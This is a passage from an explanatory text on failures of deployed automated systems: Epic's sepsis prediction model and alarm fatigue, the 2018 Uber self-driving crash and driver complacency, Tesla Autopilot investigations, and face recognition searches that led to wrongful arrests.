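At Michigan the prevalence was 6.6% (2,552 / 38,455), the sensitivity was 33.0%, and the false alarm rate was 17.1% (6,128 / 35,903). The top of the fraction is therefore 0.330 × 0.066 = 0.022, and the bottom is 0.022 + 0.171 × 0.934 = 0.181, which gives 12%. Staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. An alarm raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of an alarm lowered it only to 5.4%.

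The next table keeps each detector's error rates fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Positive predictive value, Epic's model at Michigan | Positive predictive value, hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 90% |
| 6.6% | 12% | 39% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% |

Even the far better detector would be wrong in three out of five alarms on Michigan's wards. The figure of eight patients per case applies only if staff respond just to the first alarm for each patient and count sepsis at any later point in the stay. If they reassessed a patient every time the score passed 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 assessments to find one case.

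Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the researchers' scenario lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. It also objected that Michigan's threshold of 6 was low, though Epic itself recommended a range of 5 to 8. The disagreement was partly about what counts as sepsis. Epic had identified cases by billing codes, and Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used an imprecise definition.

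### Other hospitals and a new disease

Nearly every hospital that bought the model used it under distribution shift, because the training data came from three health systems and ended in 2015. Hospitals also bill for sepsis differently, so the label meant different things at different hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that a study of nine hospitals found the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. One would expect this if the model partly measured general illness, since a high pulse and an abnormal blood count distinguish a septic patient from people with broken legs but not from people having chemotherapy.

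Conditions can also change within one hospital. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alarms because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) gives distribution shift as one possible cause, since the model had not been trained on COVID-19 patients. But more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alarms may have correctly signalled severe illness, and even accurate alarms can disrupt an overstretched ward.

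### Label leakage

*Label leakage* occurs when a model's inputs contain clues to the answer, but those clues will be missing or no longer useful when someone needs the prediction. Epic's developers dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work, and the model also used antibiotics as an input.

Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at 9:00, orders a blood culture to look for bacteria, and starts antibiotics at 9:30. The antibiotic order raises the score, and the alarm goes off at 9:45. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:15. A test that compares the alarm with the formal criteria records a correct prediction half an hour in advance, but the doctor learned nothing from the alarm. The score relied on a sign that treatment had already begun, as the X-ray models did with the chest drain.

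*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to assess sepsis) before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

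| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment or testing as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the chance that a flagged patient had sepsis was about the same as for any patient in the hospital.

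Part of that fall occurs because a patient's record holds less information early in the stay, not because of leakage. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Having less data could therefore account for roughly 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop. The rest is consistent with Epic's model relying on what doctors had already done.

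### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can now train the model on their own records. Local training addresses differences between hospitals, but not later changes within a hospital.

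*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate tests.

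In that study, staff could see the new version's alarms, which may have prompted some of the orders that define a Sepsis-3 case. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. Across 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, the AUC was 0.89. Discarding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUC, but discarding those made after the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75.

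These results are much better than the first version's, but they overstate the model's performance in some ways. The model gives unreliable scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria during that hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. Sepsis-3 also requires a clinician to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having it.

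The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false or needless ones. Each false alarm takes up a few minutes of a nurse's or doctor's time and gives them reason to expect the next to be false too. They answer more slowly or close the pop-up without reading it, and eventually they treat true alarms the same way. Users learn this form of under-reliance from accurate experience of the machine.

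Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, report that users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of clinical alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to handle them. If staff answered true and false alarms equally often, a model that detected 33% of patients with sepsis would lead to a response for only about 15% of them, even at a 45% response rate.

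An override rate does not measure fatigue by itself, however. When 88% of alarms are false, a doctor who dismisses most of them may be judging every patient correctly. Doctors also dismiss true alarms for patients they are already treating. At Mott Children's Hospital in Michigan, sepsis alarms often went off after bedside staff had identified sepsis, and routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alarms, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. To prove fatigue, a study would have to show that staff miss more true alarms as false ones accumulate. The 2021 Michigan study counted alarms and did not observe how staff reacted to them. Most of the evidence that staff stop paying attention comes from reports from hospitals, such as the nurses' complaints in April 2020.

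The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions made the opposite mistake. The suggestions they received were usually right, while most sepsis alarms are wrong. In both cases, people adjusted to the machine's usual performance and responded wrongly to the exceptions. One person can also make both mistakes with the same system, by ignoring its alarms and taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that the patient is safe.

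### Raising the threshold

Raising the score needed to trigger an alarm reduces the number of alarms but misses more patients. At Mass General Brigham, the new version caught 82% of the 5,832 sepsis cases at a threshold of 9, and 11% of its alarms were right. At a higher threshold, it caught 60% of cases, and 20% of its alarms were right. Switching to the higher threshold would remove about 23,000 false alarms and miss about 1,300 more patients, or one for every 18 false alarms avoided.

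The higher threshold could still help more patients if staff paid more attention to the remaining alarms. If staff answered half of all alarms at the lower threshold, they would respond to 41% of sepsis cases. To match this at the higher threshold, they would need to answer 69% of alarms. Neither 2026 study measured how response rates change with the threshold, so a hospital has to measure this itself.

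*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an earlier hospital alert whose false positives had led clinicians to disengage. The researchers chose the threshold for its replacement to avoid alarm fatigue, and accepted a sensitivity of 76%, below their target of 80%.

### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, drew a much better response from clinicians. Over two years at five hospitals, it raised 31,591 alarms in 469,419 encounters, or about 7%, and its sensitivity was 82%. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians entered an assessment for 89% of the alarms and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they assessed. That 38% isn't directly comparable with the 12% for Epic's model, because the clinicians judging the TREWS alarms had just seen them, which may have influenced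 their assessments.

Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), which summarises the result, cautions that the clinicians' responses were not randomly assigned. Clinicians may confirm alarms faster when the sepsis is obvious or the ward has enough staff, and the researchers' statistical adjustments may not have removed such differences.

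Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals about how they used the system. The hospital had turned off its previous rule-based alert, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for the same test. At the clinicians' request, the developers delayed each TREWS alarm until the patient's record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Staff got somewhat less warning, but they could check at the bedside whether the alarm made sense. Nurses used the alarms to decide whom to see first, and doctors treated them as a prompt to look again but made the diagnosis themselves. Clinicians could also question the developers and adjust the system's sensitivity.

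None of those interviewed fully understood the model, and they did not think an explanation of how it reached a particular result would change their decisions. They came to trust it by seeing how it performed on many patients and by hearing from colleagues who used it. Some worried that others would rely on the tool for decisions and stop assessing patients.

Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, argues that involving clinicians in the design was a major reason for the better results, but acknowledges that the two systems also differed in training data, prediction target and institutional support. Because of these other differences, comparing the two systems cannot show whether the clinicians' involvement mattered that much.

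Randomised trials give stronger evidence that sepsis alarms can help, though on less ambitious measures. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a Thai trial in which 68% of patients in the machine learning alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% of those given usual care. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that in a randomised comparison using Epic's first version, emergency patients whose clinicians saw the warnings got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alarms there went to pharmacists as well as to the patient's doctors and nurses, so more than one person could act on them.

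## The 2018 Uber test car crash and drivers who stop watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, but neither the system nor the driver braked for her.

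The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, had access to Uber's recordings. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash nearly to the tenth of a second.

### The last six seconds

The car detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its *tracking history* (its earlier positions) and the usual goal of objects with that label. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane usually continues along it.

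| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | | Driver looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
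| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Software recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1.0 | | | Driver looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Driver turns the wheel |

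Herzberg was crossing from left to right, towards the car's lane. Each time her label changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. The only labels that lasted long enough for a new record to build up were "vehicle" and "bicycle". Vehicles and bicycles usually travel along a lane, so the software predicted that she would too.

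Even if the software had labelled the pedestrian correctly, it might not have predicted the crossing, because it never assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept labelling them a pedestrian. Uber trained its drivers to watch for people crossing mid-block, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

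### Brittle perception

*Brittleness* is a system's tendency to fail badly after a small change in its input or conditions. Mistaking a person with a bicycle for a cyclist is a small error, since a car should avoid both, but it had a large effect in Uber's software because changing the pedestrian's label erased the evidence that she was moving. A human driver who can't tell whether a shape ahead is a cyclist or a pedestrian can still see it moving into the lane.

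A learned perception model will get some labels wrong, especially for a sight as unusual as someone walking a bicycle across a dark road. But Uber's engineers decided what the rest of the software did when the label kept changing, and they gave it no cautious response to an object it could not classify. The software treated anything labelled "other" as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The engineers could have programmed the car to slow down until the object was identifiable.

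After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the revised version labelled Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result is only modest evidence of how the software would handle other unusual objects, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this crash.

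### The second without braking

The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration of gravity) or a very abrupt increase in braking. It then waited one second, without alerting the driver, to check that the hazard was real and to give the driver time to act. If the hazard remained but the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The hospitals that raised their sepsis thresholds faced a similar trade-off.

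The collision was unavoidable only under the limits built into the software. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet. Based on the recorded speeds, Herzberg was about 73 feet ahead when the software recognised the emergency. If the car had braked fully at that instant, it would have stopped just short of her or, because brakes take a moment to build up force, hit her at a much lower speed.

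The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test with a real car and a moving dummy, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

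### What the driver was doing

Before setting off, the driver put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. Her account streamed a television show throughout the trip. A cabin camera showed that she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On her first lap of the test route, she looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction.

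The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided her or reduced the force of the impact. A police officer who drove the same car along the road at night could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there.

### Why monitoring fails

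Even a driver without a phone would have found it hard to watch well for a whole shift. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a pointer that moved one step around a dial every second and occasionally moved two. They missed about one in six of the double steps during the first half hour and about one in four after that, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. A person supervising an automated car has almost as little to do as Mackworth's subjects, although a road is more interesting than a dial.

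Trust learned over many uneventful trips explains the Tempe crash better than the vigilance decrement does, because the driver had put her phone in place before the drive began. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Each time she looked away and nothing happened, she had more reason to think it was safe to do so again. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, though it also called her 26.5-second look at the console deliberate.

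People are more likely to miss a failure when a system rarely fails. They look less often because looking rarely reveals anything, and they may need stronger evidence before they believe that something is wrong. This can cancel much of the benefit of a better machine. Suppose a car fails once every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 90% of the failures, so that one gets through every 10,000 miles. Engineers then make the car ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and catches only 50%. One failure now gets through every 20,000 miles, so the tenfold improvement in the car has only halved the rate of uncaught failures.

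A distracted driver also needs time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator. When prompted, the drivers took a median of about 4.6 seconds to take control, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. They had no reason to hurry because nothing was wrong, and people can react faster in an emergency. But Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

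### Who took the blame

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Streetsblog USA reported in 2019 that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the drivers' job would be.

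About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. A new tablet had simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events, but the remaining driver now had to do both jobs, with no colleague in the car to object to phone use. Supervisors rarely watched the cabin recordings. Their occasional checks over ten months still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy, so the Tempe driver was not unusual in using a phone. Uber fired nine of the 18 and retrained the others.

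The NTSB also faulted Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as another contributing factor and said drugs may have affected her judgement.

Only the driver faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

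The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts focused on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the controls and automation had helped cause them.

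Much of the Tempe case fits her argument. Uber disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, delayed its own system's braking, withheld the alert, removed the second crew member and seldom checked on the remaining one. Each decision made avoiding a crash depend more on one person doing a task that people are known to do badly.

Holding the driver responsible is justified because she had a clear duty and the means to carry it out. Elish writes about people who had limited control over a system, whereas the Tempe driver could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake or steering wheel. She had completed three weeks of training, and company policy banned phones. Streaming a show is also a much clearer fault than missing a hazard while trying to watch for it. But these points don't show that she should have been the only one held responsible. Uber could foresee that some drivers would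 stop watching, and it had already caught 18 using phones.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Millions of car owners now supervise an automated driving system, as the Tempe driver did, but without her training. Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. It excluded 489 of them for reasons such as too little data or another driver being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.

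NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 of these frontal crashes.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 82% of 135 incidents with usable records, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. A driver can hold the wheel while thinking about something else. Fortune (2022) reported an earlier NHTSA finding that drivers in many of the crashes had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, yet took no action.

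These figures cover only crashes, so they leave out every time a driver caught the system's mistake. They also cannot show whether Autopilot makes crashes more or less frequent per mile. Tesla's automatic reports mostly cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police.

NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' systems and concluded that Tesla had combined unusually permissive automation with weak checks on the driver's attention. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot's steering switched off, while rival systems paused and then resumed. This discouraged Tesla drivers from steering and could leave them without automatic steering when they thought it was still on. NHTSA found 111 crashes in which the driver had apparently switched it off by accident.

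In December 2023 Tesla recalled all its US cars with Autopilot, about two million, to strengthen the warnings to drivers. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after linking at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse by drivers. It immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked.

### Names and advertising

NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which it said could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other companies generally use words such as "assist". *What's in a Name?* (2020), a survey by Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports this concern. Teoh asked roughly 2,000 drivers about five systems, giving only their names. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. The survey measured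 first impressions. Using the car may correct them, or it may lead drivers to trust the system more, as apparently happened with the Tempe driver.

Tesla calls its more capable system "Full Self-Driving", although it too requires supervision. Drivers have sued Tesla, accusing it of misleading customers about what its cars can do. In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they had not proved that every member saw the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider, Law360 reports.

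### The Florida verdict and later cases

Unlike the Arizona criminal case, a Florida civil case divided the blame for a fatal crash between the driver and the carmaker. In April 2019 George McGee was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

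Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial (Electrek, 2026). It argued that it should not have to pay for a distracted driver's actions, but the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped make him inattentive (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

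Tesla appealed. In July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce announced a brief asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to do the same or to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

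Full Self-Driving has led to new investigations. NHTSA opened one in October 2025 into 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights and changing into lanes of oncoming traffic. The reports covered 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In June 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over the death of a pedestrian hit by a car using the system (DaSilva, 2026, *Tesla Quietly Settles Suit Over Pedestrian Killed By FSD*).

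Early accounts of such crashes can be misleading. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026). The NTSB found in July that he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

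### Cars without a driver

If a car has no driver, no one has to watch for rare failures from behind the wheel. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

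People still decide where and in what weather driverless cars may run, maintain their sensors, and help them remotely when they get stuck. The cars' software can also misclassify a crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software misclassified the impact as a side collision. The taxi then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. A driver in the taxi would probably have known that she was underneath. Remote staff can help only if the car's sensors show them the problem and the car stays still until they respond.

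## Face recognition searches that ended in wrongful arrests

Police use face recognition to identify a person in a photograph, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares the face with a *gallery* of photographs of named people, often mugshots and driver's licence photographs. Unlocking a phone with its owner's face takes one such comparison, but a police search can make tens of millions, and each is another chance to match the wrong person.

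### How a search finds innocent people

A model converts each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. Developers train the model to produce similar vectors for photographs of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photographs of different people. When an officer submits the unknown face, called the *probe*, the software converts it too, scores every photograph in the gallery for similarity to it, and returns the closest. Some systems return every face above a set score, while others return a fixed number of faces, even if none of them looks much like the probe.

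The *false match rate* is the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold.

**expected false matches = gallery size × false match rate**

Searching a gallery of 10 million faces with a false match rate of one in a million returns about ten lookalikes on average. The table applies two hypothetical rates to that gallery and to two real ones. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) gives the size of the St. Louis gallery, and the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida lawsuit, gives the size of Florida's in 2022.

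| Gallery | Images | Expected false matches at one in a million | At one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis area | 250,000 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Hypothetical | 10 million | 10 | 100 |
| Florida | 38.5 million | 38.5 | 385 |

At best, the list from the 10-million-face gallery contains the offender and ten innocent people. If the offender is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is innocent, and the list looks much the same. Bayes' rule applies here as it did to the sepsis alarms, most of which were false because few patients had sepsis. In a face search, at most one person in the gallery is the offender. A bigger gallery is more likely to include the offender, but also more likely to include someone who looks very like them, so false candidates tend to be more convincing in a large search than in a small one.

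Poor images make false matches more likely. Gallery photographs usually show a well-lit face looking straight at the camera, but a surveillance camera may capture a blurred face from above, half in shadow. The model then has fewer details for telling similar people apart.

Error rates can also differ between demographic groups. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, according to The Washington Post, possibly because developers had trained it mostly on photographs of white men. If the error rate for one group were one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, searching a gallery with 100,000 people from that group would yield about ten lookalikes. But the 2019 figure describes the worst software tested and cannot be applied to a product that police use today.

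The Post knew of eight people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a face recognition search, and seven of them were Black. The eighth, Jason Vernau, was the man in the video, but he had cashed a legitimate cheque at a Miami bank on the same day that somebody else cashed a fraudulent one there. Eight cases are too few to show how much of the racial disparity comes from the software and how much from whose mugshots are in the databases or whom the police search for.

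### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in the separate city of West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran fake IDs through their own face recognition software, as Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. The search returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Fargo detective Lucas Heck then requested a warrant for her arrest.

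US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). While she was there, the authorities also dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated Tennessee case, so the face recognition search may not account for all 108 days. North Dakota then held her on a $100,000 bond that she could not pay. By Christmas Eve, after more than five months in custody, she had lost her home, car and dog. She was released that day after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

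In September 2026 Lipps sued Heck and the city of Fargo for $10 million. She alleges that she did not resemble the woman on the surveillance video in build, facial features or tattoos, and that Heck did not investigate properly before seeking the warrant, as ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports. She also alleges that he did not disclose that the match came from the photograph on the fake ID and not from the video. This omission would matter even if the software had matched the photograph correctly, because a fake ID may not show the person who carries it, so a match to its photograph doesn't place anyone in the bank.

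Fargo denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). In March 2026, the police first said that they had used the right safeguards. About a week later, then-chief Dave Zibolski apologised, acknowledged "investigative errors" and said that the tool should not have been used. The department then issued a temporary directive that requires a unit commander to approve each search and allows only state or federal agencies to run it, according to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026).

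### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing over his arrest in August 2024. The following account comes from his lawyers' allegations in the ACLU complaint.

In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer photographed the surveillance footage with a phone as it played on a computer screen. The lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, sent images to other agencies. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and reported a "93% match" with a man named Dillon, but did not say how many other people the search had returned or how they had scored.

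A score of 93% measures how close two vectors are on the software's own scale, not the probability that the photographs show the same person. That probability also depends on the size of the gallery and whether the offender is in it. A dozen people could all score 93% against the same probe photograph, but at most one of them could be the offender.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, which is more than 300 miles from his home, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell answered that he was convinced Dillon was the man. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a regular customer, which was unlikely to be true of someone who lived so far away. A search of licence plate readers found no record of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the date of the incident, although he could have travelled some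 other way. None of this was in the warrant application. O'Connell also never asked McDonald's for ordering or payment records, although the suspect had probably ordered online.

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. An officer who is sure the match is correct will take a denial for a lie and see little reason to check an alibi. Dillon's lawyers go further and accuse O'Connell of leaving out evidence deliberately or recklessly. Prosecutors dropped the charges about two months after the arrest.

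ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff said they could not comment. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs Florida's search system, said that its training presents the software as "an investigative tool only" and that results are never "matches". The office said that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat a search result alone as grounds for an arrest, and that liability rested solely with any officer who did so. Dillon originally sued the office too, but his amended complaint does not name it.

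### Why a witness who recognises the candidate adds little

O'Connell sought confirmation. A colleague showed the restaurant's manager photographs of Dillon and five other men, and the manager wrote that she was "100%" sure it was Dillon. The warrant application presented her choice and the software's result as though each supported the other.

The software match and the line-up identification are not independent. The software had chosen Dillon from millions of photographs because he looked like the man on the footage. Police choose the other people in a line-up, called fillers, to resemble the suspect. If the software picked an innocent suspect for his likeness to the offender, the fillers will usually look less like the offender than he does, because they were chosen to resemble him. A witness with a good memory may then pick the innocent man for the same reason the software did. Gary Wells,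 a psychologist who studies eyewitness mistakes, told The Washington Post that police may in effect "trick" a witness in this way without realising it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much value as evidence the line-up loses. Suppose a search returns the offender and ten lookalikes, and an officer picks one of the eleven at random. The chance that this suspect is guilty is 1 in 11, or 9%. Suppose also that a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 60% of the time.

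| How often the witness would pick an innocent suspect | Effect of a pick on the odds of guilt | Chance of guilt after a pick |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (looks no more like the offender than the fillers do) | Multiplies them by 6 | 38% |
| 50% (close lookalike) | Multiplies them by 1.2 | 11% |

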